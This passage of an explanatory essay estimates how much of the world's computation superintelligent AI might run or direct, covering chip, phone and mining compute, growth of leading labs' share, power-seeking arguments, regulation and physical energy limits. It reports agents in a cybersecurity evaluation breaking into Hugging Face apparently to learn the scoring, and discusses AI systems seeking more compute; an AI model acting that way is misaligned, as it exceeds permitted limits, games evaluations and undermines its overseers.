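Phones spend most of their time doing little, however. A typical battery holds about 15 watt-hours, so a phone that uses one full charge a day draws about 0.6 watts on average, including its screen and radio. All 4.5 billion phones together would draw less than 3 gigawatts. At the ratio of chips to power in OpenAI's data centres, the world's AI chips would draw about 18 gigawatts at full load. AI chips therefore probably do much more computation than phones, even if phones have more capacity.

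A large AI model would also have trouble using the spare capacity. Xue, Madhyastha and colleagues note in *On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge for Foundation Model Training* (2025) that an app on a phone can typically use only 512 megabytes of memory, while training even a fairly small language model can take over a terabyte. Devices also drop out. If each has a 1% chance of disconnecting in any hour, a group of 1,024 loses one about every six minutes.

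Xue and colleagues designed a system that gives each device a small piece of the arithmetic and reassigns that piece if the device drops out. They tested it with up to 8,192 devices. If those were all phones doing 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s each, their combined peak speed would match that of about 130 Nvidia A100s, which are older AI chips.

#### Cryptocurrency mining

Bitcoin mining may involve far more operations than AI does. Miners compete to find a number that passes a mathematical test, and in late 2025 their machines were making roughly 10²¹ guesses a second. Each guess takes a few thousand simple operations on whole numbers, so the total was a few times 10²⁴ operations a second, or about a hundred times the peak rate of the world's AI chips.

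In FLOP/s, however, these machines score zero, because they do no floating-point arithmetic. They also can't run an AI model or anything else, since their circuits carry out only this one test. If they use about 20 joules per trillion guesses, as fairly recent models do, they draw about 20 gigawatts, close to the figure for AI chips:

| Hardware, late 2025 | Operations per second | Power |
|---|---|---|
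| AI chips in service | 3 × 10²² (8-bit, peak) | 18 gigawatts at full load |
| Smartphones | 4.5 × 10²¹ (32-bit, peak) | Under 3 gigawatts |
| Bitcoin miners | A few times 10²⁴ (whole-number steps) | 20 gigawatts |

Electricity use is a crude way to compare computing power, but it doesn't require deciding what one operation is worth. *Natural Intelligence* estimates that all the world's computing uses about 100 gigawatts, which would put AI chips' share at a little under a fifth. Their share of useful arithmetic would be larger, because they do more of it per watt than older hardware. If every operation counted equally, cryptocurrency miners would account for nearly all computation done by machines, and no superintelligent system could take over that share without replacing the mining hardware.

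### How fast the leading developers' share could grow

OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's running AI computing power at the end of 2025. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the two start at 20% and quadruple their computing power every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

*share after t years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ*

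| Year | Share of the two leaders | Growth of everyone else's computing power during the year |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | |
| 1 | 27% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 36% | 2.6 times |
| 3 | 47% | 2.4 times |
| 4 | 63% | 2.1 times |
| 5 | 84% | 1.3 times |

The share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% just before the end of the fifth year. It would reach 100% about seven months later, so the two growth rates can't both last. The last column shows that they become hard to sustain even earlier. In the fifth year, the world's other companies, including Google and Meta, could add only 28% to their chips on average, after more than doubling them the year before.

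The result depends heavily on how much faster the leaders' computing power grows than the world total. If the leaders tripled their computing power each year while the world total grew 2.5-fold, their share would take nearly four years to double and more than seven and a half years to reach 80%.

So far the leading AI companies have kept buying computing power. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on it in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reports even larger commitments by Anthropic. These deals cover several years, and some of the hardware doesn't exist yet.

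Other companies could slow the leaders down by refusing to give up their chips. Long contracts already commit much of the cloud companies' hardware, and Google and Meta have profitable uses for their own. Frontier models from Google, or cheap models that anyone can download, could also win customers from OpenAI and Anthropic, leaving both companies with less money for chips.

If the leaders came to use most of the world's chips, they could grow only as fast as the industry made new ones. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and took up most of the large cloud companies' operating profits. Epoch AI calculates that for the leaders' computing power to grow fourfold every year, this spending would then have to more than double annually, even with better chips. Only doubling each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would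 bring it to $8 trillion by 2030. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

Manufacturing could also limit growth. AI chips need special memory and packaging that joins it to the processor, and the four largest designers of these chips used over 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025. Diverting advanced logic chips from phone makers would therefore yield few extra AI chips until suppliers expanded memory and packaging production.

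The leaders' share could keep rising even if spending slowed, because it depends on how fast they grow compared with everyone else. If money became scarce, smaller developers might have to give up their chips first.

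## Whether superintelligent systems would take the largest share

Even if superintelligent systems exist and can run on ordinary AI chips, they might do only a small part of the world's machine computation, because people have many other uses for the chips. They might also control what most of the chips do without running on them. Several of the best-known arguments about superintelligence and resources support this possibility better than the idea that the systems would run on most of the chips themselves.

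### What a chip can earn

Owners of chips usually rent them to whoever pays most, so computation tends to go to its most valuable use. An H100 costs about $28,000, or 64 cents an hour over five years. Electricity adds about 14 cents an hour at the price Shiller uses, 20 cents a kilowatt-hour. If one superintelligent engineer needed ten H100s, its hardware and power would cost about $8 an hour, not counting buildings, cooling and staff. If its work were worth $100 an hour, each chip would bring in $10 an hour, and a company that made only $2 an hour from the same chip would earn more by renting it out.

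High pay increases the number of human engineers only slowly, because training them takes years, whereas a company can copy software as soon as it has spare hardware. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes this advantage for emulated brains. Once one emulation could do research, its owners could make a hundred copies, run them fast enough to do years of work in weeks, and reset them to a rested state so they never had to sleep.

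Companies that can copy a superintelligent system would no longer be short of workers, but they would still be short of chips. Each new copy would probably be worth less than the last, because earlier copies would already have taken the best projects. Companies would stop adding copies once another one would earn no more per chip than a recommender system or a weather model.

In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro describes the same rule for the parts of a single AI system and calls it the "resource balance principle". If one part would gain more from extra computation than the others, the system should shift computation to it until the gains are equal.

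The rule gives a simple formula for the whole world's chips. Suppose that each doubling of the chips used for superintelligent work adds *a* units of value, and each doubling of the chips used for everything else adds *b*. The most valuable division gives superintelligent work this share:

*x = a / (a + b)*

Superintelligent work gets 75% of the chips if *a* is three times *b*, and 25% if *a* is a third of *b*. The share can be that low even if the first few superintelligent systems are the most valuable machines ever built, because it depends on how much value the last chip adds. That is much harder to forecast than whether superintelligence would be valuable.

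There is some reason to expect *a* to be large. People have limited time to watch videos or talk to a virtual friend, so population size limits demand for these services. But Shiller thinks research in fields like mathematics and biochemistry could absorb almost unlimited computation. If so, research would take a rising share of chips as their number grew. If superintelligent systems did that research mostly by thinking, they would run on most of the chips, and the prediction would be true in its literal sense.

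Shiller also lists uses for spare computation that don't require superintelligence. Scientists could simulate the climate or molecules in far more detail. Companies could use 10,000 times as much computation as they do now to make a customer's picture slightly better.

### The cheapest model that will do

Most users choose the cheapest model that is good enough. Someone who wants to know when a parcel will arrive does not need a system that can outdo every physicist. If nearly all requests are this simple, small models will answer nearly all of them.

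But small models could answer most requests while large ones did most of the computation. Suppose a superintelligent model receives a fraction *q* of all requests and uses *c* times as much computation per request as a small model. Its share of the computation is

*qc / (qc + 1 − q)*

which gives these results:

| Requests sent to the superintelligent model | 100 times the computation per request | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |
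|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% | 91% | 99% |

If one request in a thousand needs superintelligence, and answering it takes 1,000 times the usual computation, the superintelligent model does about half the computation. The objection is therefore strong only if such requests are very rare or superintelligence takes fairly little computation to run.

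The computation needed to run a model of given ability has been falling quickly, so a superintelligent model may well become cheap to run. If its computation per request fell from 1,000 to 100 times that of a small model, and it still received 0.1% of requests, its share of computation would fall from 50% to 9%. But a lower price would probably attract more requests, and if its requests rose tenfold, its share would return to 50%.

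The table covers only requests to AI models. Computers also compress video, search indexes of web pages and simulate the weather, and none of this requires intelligence once someone has written the program. A superintelligent AI might make these programs faster, but they would still be ordinary software.

Superintelligent systems could also increase the amount of ordinary computation, because they would use ordinary software. An engineer designing an aircraft wing simulates the airflow on a computer instead of calculating it by hand, and a superintelligent engineer would have the same reason to do so. If it could design a thousand wings a day, it might need a thousand simulations a day.

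### Idle chips

Shiller thinks most of the world's computing capacity will probably be idle. Armies might keep drones with powerful processors in warehouses, and people might carry phones with advanced chips that they need only once every five or ten minutes. Data centres may also keep chips idle so they can respond quickly when demand rises.

Idle chips make it harder for superintelligent systems to use most of the world's computing capacity, but not to do most of its computation. If 70% of capacity is idle, superintelligent systems use 20%, and other software uses 10%, then superintelligent systems do two-thirds of the computation.

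Running more copies on spare chips would also be cheap. The owner has already paid for the hardware, so in the earlier example, using an otherwise idle H100 costs only about 14 cents an hour in electricity. This applies mainly to data centres, because phones have too little memory for a large model and often disconnect.

### How much might run digital minds

Shiller has made a rare numerical estimate of how much hardware one class of advanced AI might use. He defines digital minds as AI systems with traits that make them natural candidates for moral concern. He estimates that they will use between 0.001% and 10% of the world's peak AI computing capacity, most likely between 0.001% and 0.1%.

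The top figure might be right if one of the best ways to build general AI were to reproduce what human brains do, either by training on human data or by copying the brain's structure. It is also based on chips running close to their peak speed, an assumption Shiller calls very optimistic. The bottom figure might be right if digital minds were a niche product, perhaps used to oversee specialised tools that needed far more computation. He says the ends of the range aren't particularly principled.

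These percentages and his hardware projections together give digital minds between 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP/s. By Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain, that equals the computation of between a thousand and 300 billion people. But even the highest percentage is well below half. If the world's chips ran at 30% of their peak on average, digital minds using 10% of peak capacity would do a third of the computation.

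But a digital mind need not be superintelligent. Shiller looks for five traits: lasting goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. He gives a system one to three points for each trait, squares the total and divides by 225, the highest possible result. A virtual friend gets 14 points and a score of 0.87, though it may be no more intelligent than the person it talks to.

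By contrast, a superintelligent system might answer any question but have no lasting goals, personality or memory of past conversations. If it got three points for intelligence and one for each of the other traits, its score would be 0.22. Systems like this could run on most of the world's chips while digital minds used 0.001%. Virtual friends could also use 10% of the chips in a world without superintelligence.

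So Shiller's percentages can't simply be taken as estimates for superintelligence. His reason for the low figure is more useful, because it would apply to a superintelligent overseer too. He suggests that if AI is good at specific skills but poor at setting priorities, a few overseers might manage very many specialised tools.

### One director and a thousand simulators

Suppose a superintelligent system designs new materials. For every chip it runs on, another 1,000 chips simulate the materials it wants to test, and together these are all the chips in the world. The simulation programs are no more intelligent than a weather model. The system's share depends on what "holding" computation means:

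| Meaning of "hold" | The system's share |
|---|---|
| Run on the chips | 0.1% |
| Decide what the chips do | 100% |
| Own the chips | 0%, if companies and governments own them all |

The system controls all of the computation but runs on only one chip in 1,001. Someone who expected superintelligent software to fill the world's chips would overestimate its share by a factor of about 1,000.

A tenth of a percent of the chips sold by the end of 2025 is also a lot of hardware. It would be 20,000 H100-equivalents, with a combined peak speed matching about 40,000 human brains on Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain.

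If a system directs *r* other chips for each chip it runs on, it runs on 1/(1 + *r*) of the total. This is more than half only if *r* is below 1, meaning the system uses more computation for its own thinking than for all its tools. Omohundro's principle implies that it would shift chips between thinking and simulation until one more chip was equally useful for either. This would probably make *r* low in pure mathematics, where most of the work is reasoning, and high in chemistry or engineering, where designs need testing.

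Here, "directing" computation means choosing what to compute and when to stop. The system in the example does this, because it decides what to simulate and when it has learned enough. Scheduling software in data centres does not, because it only decides which chip runs which job, while people and other programs choose the jobs. If a person had to approve every simulation, the person and the system would share control, and 100% would be too high.

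### Handing over decisions

Superintelligent systems could direct most chips simply because people asked them to. A company that waits for managers to approve each decision may lose customers to one that lets AI decide at once. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an early form of this delegation, the company's growing use of AI in its own research.

The speed of the change would depend on how much faster AI-directed computing power grew than the rest. Suppose companies that let AI direct their chips start with 1% of the world's computing power and double it every year, while everyone else's grows by 50% a year. The first group would have more than half after 16 years. If everyone else's grew by 90% a year, it would take about 90 years. Slower companies would probably copy the faster ones long before then, so AI could come to direct most chips without the chips changing owners.

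Governments face similar pressure. When the heads of several AI companies backed a slower pace of development in September 2026, President Donald Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). A government that thinks this way will be reluctant to keep requiring slow human approvals once its rivals have dropped them.

But competition doesn't always favour handing decisions to AI. A bank or power company may lose more from one serious mistake than it gains from a year of faster decisions, and courts and insurers may insist that a person remain responsible. Even where AI does take over, the argument shows only that it would decide how to use the chips, and it might need very few of them for its own thinking.

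### Seeking more computing power

Superintelligent systems might also try to gain control of more chips themselves. Omohundro's example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. With more computation it could look further ahead and win more often, so it has a reason to get more. Most other goals would also give a system a reason to get more computation. Omohundro calls tendencies like this one "drives" and expects AI systems to act on them unless something explicitly counteracts them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares try to state this argument mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*.

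Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue the same means, which he calls "instrumental convergence". He thinks a superintelligence with no rivals would still want more computation than it needs to run its own mind, because it could use the extra to think faster or for longer, improve its defences, or simulate whole civilisations.

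An agent with a very limited goal might still keep seeking resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count, and then to check it again. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but the agent would have no reason to stop if using the resources had no downside for it.

These uses support different interpretations of the prediction. A system that used extra chips to think faster would itself be running on them, while one that used them to simulate civilisations or count paperclips might only be directing the computation.

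Thorstad thinks the argument moves too quickly from what would be useful to what an agent will do. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI with several goals might hold back in the same way. He mainly attacks the claim that an AI would want enough power to disempower humanity permanently, which is very different from wanting some power.

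The prediction doesn't require superintelligent systems to break laws or disempower anyone, because they could earn money and rent most of the world's chips. But they would have to want a very large amount of computing power, and the fact that more is useful doesn't show that they would. Most people would find a bigger house useful, but few spend their lives trying to get the biggest one possible.

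Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. GPT-4o refused on moral grounds, and Thorstad argues that systems trained on human language are unlikely to pursue one badly stated goal regardless of the consequences.

This is weak evidence about behaviour, because an agent may defend a rule in conversation and then break it during a long task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to want to learn how the evaluation was scored. So today's agents will sometimes cross clear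 limits for a narrow purpose, but wanting information for one task is very different from wanting ever more computing power.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that we can predict much from it. Without knowing an agent's goals, we often can't tell which of its options would give it more power, such as running a bank or running a newspaper.

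Amounts of computing power are easier to rank, since a million chips can do everything that a thousand can. But an agent has to give something up to get more chips, and one whose goal was to protect a forest might do better to spend its money on land.

Tarsney thinks the argument from goals is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Bostrom similarly says that an agent with equally powerful competitors may not find it worthwhile to acquire more resources, or may find that others have already taken them. The first superintelligent systems would probably be in this position, because they would run on other people's chips and compete with similar systems from rival companies. The argument is therefore weakest for the period that forecasts like Altman's cover.

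### Whether owners would stay in charge

People own the world's chips today, and they might stay in charge by continuing to own them. AI would do the work, and people would collect the profits and choose how to invest them.

The history of Europe's landowners gives a reason to doubt that the owners of today's data centres would stay dominant. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, the landowners owned most of the capital and largely controlled politics. Within one or two centuries they had lost their dominant position, often peacefully, because most of the growth came from factories and railways that other people built. Data centre owners could likewise keep everything they have and still fall behind if future growth came from assets they didn't own.

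Small losses could also add up. If people's share of the world's wealth shrank by 1% with every round of investment, it would halve after 69 rounds, or after just over three if it shrank by 20% each time. Faster growth would make the rounds shorter.

But the lost share would have to go to someone, and AI systems can't legally own property today. Governments could keep it that way, or tax the systems' earnings and give the money to people. Shiller expects few "free agents", his term for AI systems that pursue their own goals and might run businesses for their own benefit. He sees no clear reason for anyone to build them, and they could be dangerous. But his estimate doesn't account for free agents copying themselves, which he says could lead to very large numbers of them.

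A more convincing reason to think ownership wouldn't be enough is that shareholders usually know much less about a company than its managers do, so they rarely overrule them on details. The gap would be far greater if the managers were superintelligent. People could then own all the chips and receive all the profits while AI made nearly every decision about how to use the chips.

Owners would still have some blunt forms of control, such as ending a lease or cutting the power. These work only if the owners can tell that something is wrong and can manage without the system.

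### Laws and company rules

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic about human control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they reject the assumption that more capable AI must become more powerful. According to the writer dkalish in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety to depend mainly on institutions, incentives and regulation. On this view, a superintelligent system could give excellent advice on how to use the world's chips while people kept the authority to ignore it.

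*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first. But it rejects the idea that AI is only a new tool, which people could control without technical breakthroughs. The disagreement matters for the prediction because authority over a system gives people little control if they can't understand or check what it is doing.

Some company heads now want stricter rules. Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Alberto reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him, but China's president, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

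Amodei followed this on 30 November 2026 with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a possible law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), the law would require risk assessments and independent tests, place outside evaluators in the companies, and allow the government to block unsafe models. It might also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.

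Anthropic has adopted a shorter, 14-day wait for its own models and delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

These measures would affect when superintelligence arrived more than how much computation it did afterwards. A 90-day wait between each of ten generations of models would delay it by a little over two years. Once a superintelligent model had passed its tests, its developer could run it on as many chips as it could pay for.

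Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei prefers to block models that pass certain thresholds of ability without matching improvements in safety. He could instead have proposed a cap on computing power, which would directly limit superintelligent systems' share of computation.

An earlier framework from Anthropic did include a computation threshold. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. GPT-4's training used about twice that much computation, and Grok 4's about 50 times. The threshold helps determine which companies must follow the rules, but doesn't limit how many chips they use. Anthropic wants to eventually replace it with a measure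 of ability, because dangerous models will probably need less and less computation to train.

Outside evaluators and the power to block models would do more to keep people in control of what the chips do. Even if they succeeded, superintelligent software could still run on most of the world's hardware. For example, a research company could use 90% of its chips to run superintelligent scientists while its human directors chose every project and could stop any of them.

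Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI in the United States. If the United States and other countries enacted and enforced such bans, superintelligent systems would neither run on the world's chips nor direct them, so the prediction would be false in every sense. If other countries didn't, the systems could still come to account for a large share of the computation abroad.

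## How far physics lets machine computation grow

Even without legal restrictions, energy supply and cooling limit how far machine computation can grow. These limits leave plenty of room for machines on Earth to do more computation than human brains. Doing more than living cells is much harder, and with today's chips it would take more power than all the sunlight that reaches the planet.

### Why computing takes energy

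The Landauer limit on the heat from erasing a bit follows from the second law of thermodynamics. A memory cell that might hold either 0 or 1 has two possible states, and after a reset to 0 it has only one. The reset lowers the cell's entropy, which measures how many states it could be in, by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much. At temperature *T*, this means they absorb heat of at least

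*E = kT ln 2*

Erasing one bit of information at 300 kelvin (27°C) takes at least about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a minimum known as Landauer's limit. An Nvidia H100 uses around 120 million times as much energy for each 8-bit operation.

Part of the gap exists because one arithmetic operation erases many bits. A chip does arithmetic with simple circuits such as the AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Three of the four possible pairs of inputs give 0, so the inputs can't be recovered from that output. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) describes a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit whole numbers with 16 AND gates and 12 adders. It needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch each time. Real chips also need circuits to control the work, so the paper allows for transistors switching up to 3,000 times per operation.

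Each switch also has to use more energy than the Landauer limit, because random heat would often flip a bit held in place by so little energy. Ho and colleagues put the minimum for a reliable switch at 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules, or 10 to 350 times the limit.

### How much better chips could get

Transistors aren't the main problem, because chips now probably spend more energy on charging the wires between them. Fetching a single bit from memory takes over 30 times as much energy as a 16-bit arithmetic operation. The energy that wires use per operation is

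*E = C × L × N × V²*

where C is the capacitance per metre of wire (how much charge it takes up per volt), L is the average length of a wire, N is the number of wires charged, and V is the voltage. Capacitance per metre has hardly changed in 15 years. Halving the voltage would cut the energy by three-quarters, but chips already run at about 0.7 volts, and Ho and colleagues doubt that practical ones could go below 0.1.

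Adding up the energy used by transistors and wires gives an estimated maximum of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, though the true limit could be about five times higher or lower. Operations on longer numbers need more circuitry. If the energy per operation rises with the square of the number of bits, the limit at 16 bits is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, about 200 times what an H100 achieves.

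At 8 bits, the same rule gives 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, about 400 times the H100's 2.8 × 10¹². The room for improvement looks larger at this precision because, as Epoch AI notes, halving the length of the numbers usually only doubles a real chip's speed. Even at this limit, an 8-bit operation would use 300,000 times the energy needed to erase one bit.

Chips could become 200 times more energy-efficient within a few decades. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) implies that this would take 16 years, or until about 2038 counting from the H100's release in 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports slower progress: leading chips do about ten times as much computation per watt as those of a decade ago. At that pace, the 200-fold gain would take until about 2045.

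The estimate covers only the current kind of chip, which represents data by electric charge and keeps memory separate from logic. It leaves out alternatives such as chips that compute with light or do arithmetic inside memory, which might save much of the energy that wires use.

Better software doesn't face the same limit, because it can do the same job with fewer operations. The energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Chips improve by only about 40% a year, so most of the drop probably comes from software. These savings let machines do more useful work without performing more operations.

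### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only to steps that lose information. The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer could in principle avoid nearly all such steps. It would keep every intermediate result, copy out the final answer, and then run the calculation backwards to return its memory to the starting state. Only the copied answer would remain, so the computer would have erased nothing. This method takes extra time and memory.

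Engineers would also have to stop wasting the energy stored in the circuits. Today's chips charge a wire suddenly and later drain it, turning the energy into heat. If the voltage rises gradually instead, the heat released is inversely proportional to the time taken, so a circuit that runs ten times more slowly would use about a tenth of the energy per operation. Ten such circuits could do the work of one fast circuit with about a tenth of the power.

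That would lose money while chips cost much more than the electricity they use. By Ho and colleagues' figures, a $30,000 H100 uses about $3,000 of electricity in five years, so spending $270,000 on nine more chips would save only $2,700. That would change if chips became very cheap or power very scarce, which seems more likely in the distant future than in the next decade. Ho and colleagues leave reversible designs out of their estimate because manufacturers would have to redesign chips substantially to use them.

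### Power for data centres

At the end of 2025, running all the AI chips that the main designers had sold would have taken about 29.6 gigawatts, up from 13.5 a year earlier, according to the AI Index. Epoch AI made the estimate by multiplying the chips' rated power, 11.8 gigawatts, by 2.5 to allow for cooling, networking and other equipment. Its documentation on chip sales suggests a multiplier of roughly two, which would lower the total to about 24 gigawatts. Actual use was lower still, because some chips were waiting to be installed and others weren't running at full power.

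Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts, according to the IEA. The agency expected this to reach 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity, and expected use by AI-focused data centres to triple. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports a newer projection of 1,000 terawatt-hours.

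Others expect much faster growth. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites research by RAND, an American think tank, that found AI data centres might need 68 gigawatts by 2027 and up to 327 gigawatts by 2030. Ostrovsky says in *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026) that AI data centres in the United States alone could reach 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if the trend continues. For comparison, American industry used an average of 120 gigawatts in 2025.

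The date when machines overtake human brains varies by several years across these forecasts. Suppose chips become 40% more efficient each year, a gain of 5.4 times in five years. If AI's power use also triples, its computing power grows 16-fold by the end of 2030. At that rate, AI chips would match all human brains, on Carlsmith's central estimate, in about mid-2035. If power use instead rises to RAND's 327 gigawatts, computing power grows almost 60-fold, and AI chips would reach that point in mid-2032.

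The IEA's forecast may be too low for this purpose. The IEA found that electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, while the power needed to run all the chips that had been sold more than doubled. A delay between sale and installation could explain part of the difference, in which case some of 2025's growth will show up in later figures. But even RAND's highest forecast implies growth of only 62% a year from the end of 2025, so all these forecasts imply that growth in the chips' power needs will slow somewhat.

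#### What is holding construction back

Grid connections are one of the main bottlenecks. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that solar and wind plants take one to five years to complete, about as long as some large data centres, but that transmission lines can take three to five times longer. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, the planned data centres would need far more power than the local grids can supply at their peak, and the IEA expects some will never be built.

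Developers can avoid the grid by generating their own electricity, usually from natural gas. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts of gas power at data centres could be running by 2030. But to keep the supply reliable, developers have to install 30% to 70% more generating equipment than they would otherwise need, and gas turbines are already scarce after orders rose 70% in 2025. The agency also expects a shortage of the special memory in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027.

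Ostrovsky is more optimistic, at least about the United States. Energy costs little compared with chips, so companies that can afford the chips can probably afford new power stations too. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre into service in 122 days. Data centres could also partly shut down when demand peaks. If this cut their yearly energy use by 0.25%, the American grid would have room for another 76 gigawatts.

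Construction has been quick so far. The combined capacity of 93 large AI sites tracked by the IEA grew from under 2 gigawatts to 17 gigawatts in two years, and should reach about 50 gigawatts when the sites are complete. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for the most powerful data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The IEA says growth could speed up after 2030, once investment has eased the shortages. Limits on power therefore seem more likely to delay machines overtaking brains in total computation than to prevent it.

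### How much computation the Earth could support

In the long run, waste heat may limit machine computation more than the supply of power does. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. Fission or fusion plants that released 1% as much heat would warm the planet roughly as much as human activity has so far. Solar power would add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway.

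One per cent is still about 40,000 times the power that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need. If half of it reached the chips, H100s could do about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP/s, or 200 times the central estimate for all human brains. Chips at the limit that Ho and colleagues estimate could do about 90,000 times as much as all brains. Those chips would need only 7 gigawatts to match the brains, which is less than the power rating of the AI chips already sold.

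### Matching the cells

Cells are far harder to match. A convenient middle value for the estimate in *Natural Intelligence* is 10³⁴ bio-ops a second. The power that machines would need to perform as many operations depends on what counts as an operation:

| Machine operation | Energy per operation (joules) | Power for 10³⁴ a second (watts) | Compared with sunlight reaching the Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
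| 8-bit operation on an H100 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 3.5 × 10²¹ | 20,000 times |
| 8-bit operation at the estimated chip limit | 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 8.5 × 10¹⁸ | 50 times |
| Transistor switch on an H100 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 3 times |
| Transistor switch at its estimated minimum | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ | 3 × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ | 0.2% to 6% |
| Erasing one bit at the Landauer limit | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 2.9 × 10¹³ | 0.02% |

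If each FLOP counts as one operation, irreversible chips of the current kind can never match the cells' computation with only the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If each transistor switch counts as one, they might eventually match it with a few per cent of that sunlight or less, although the minimum energy for a switch leaves out the energy that wires use.

Living things use far less power. A machine performing 10³⁴ operations a second on 10¹⁴ watts, the low end of what photosynthesis captures, could use only 10⁻²⁰ joules per operation, about three and a half times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit. No ordinary chip could do a FLOP with so little energy, since even the simplest multiplication involves about 30 switches, but a reversible computer might.

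This comparison is partly circular, because Lloyd and Reilly derived their count from the energy of chemical bonds, which guarantees that each bio-op uses about 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ joules. If only some reactions count as computation, machines need far fewer operations to match cells. For example, today's transistors running on 10¹⁴ watts could switch as often as cells add amino acids to proteins.

Beyond the Earth, power is much less of a problem. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and a hundred-thousandth of that would run about 5 × 10¹⁸ H100s, enough to perform 10³⁴ FLOP/s. At ten kilograms of hardware each, they would weigh about 2% as much as the asteroid belt.

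The number of chips is the greater obstacle, since the 5 × 10¹⁸ needed is 250 billion times the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. If the stock grew by 30% a year, it would take a century to reach that number. Matching Kurian's much higher estimate for life, 5 × 10⁴¹ operations a second, would take the power output of more than 450 Suns with today's chips, or slightly more than one Sun with chips at their estimated efficiency limit.

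### Data centres in orbit

Several companies are exploring putting AI chips in space. The American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an H100 in November 2025, and Google plans to launch two test satellites with its own chips by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres.

A satellite in the right orbit is in sunlight almost all the time and doesn't need a grid connection. Above the atmosphere, each square metre facing the Sun receives about 1,360 watts, and good solar panels might turn a quarter of that into electricity. A one-gigawatt data centre would therefore need about three square kilometres of panels.

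A data centre in orbit would also need large radiators. Space has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite can cool itself only by giving off infrared light. A flat radiator at 27°C loses about 920 watts per square metre, counting both sides, so getting rid of a gigawatt of heat takes a little over one square kilometre of radiator. Hotter radiators could be smaller, but the chips would have to run hotter too.

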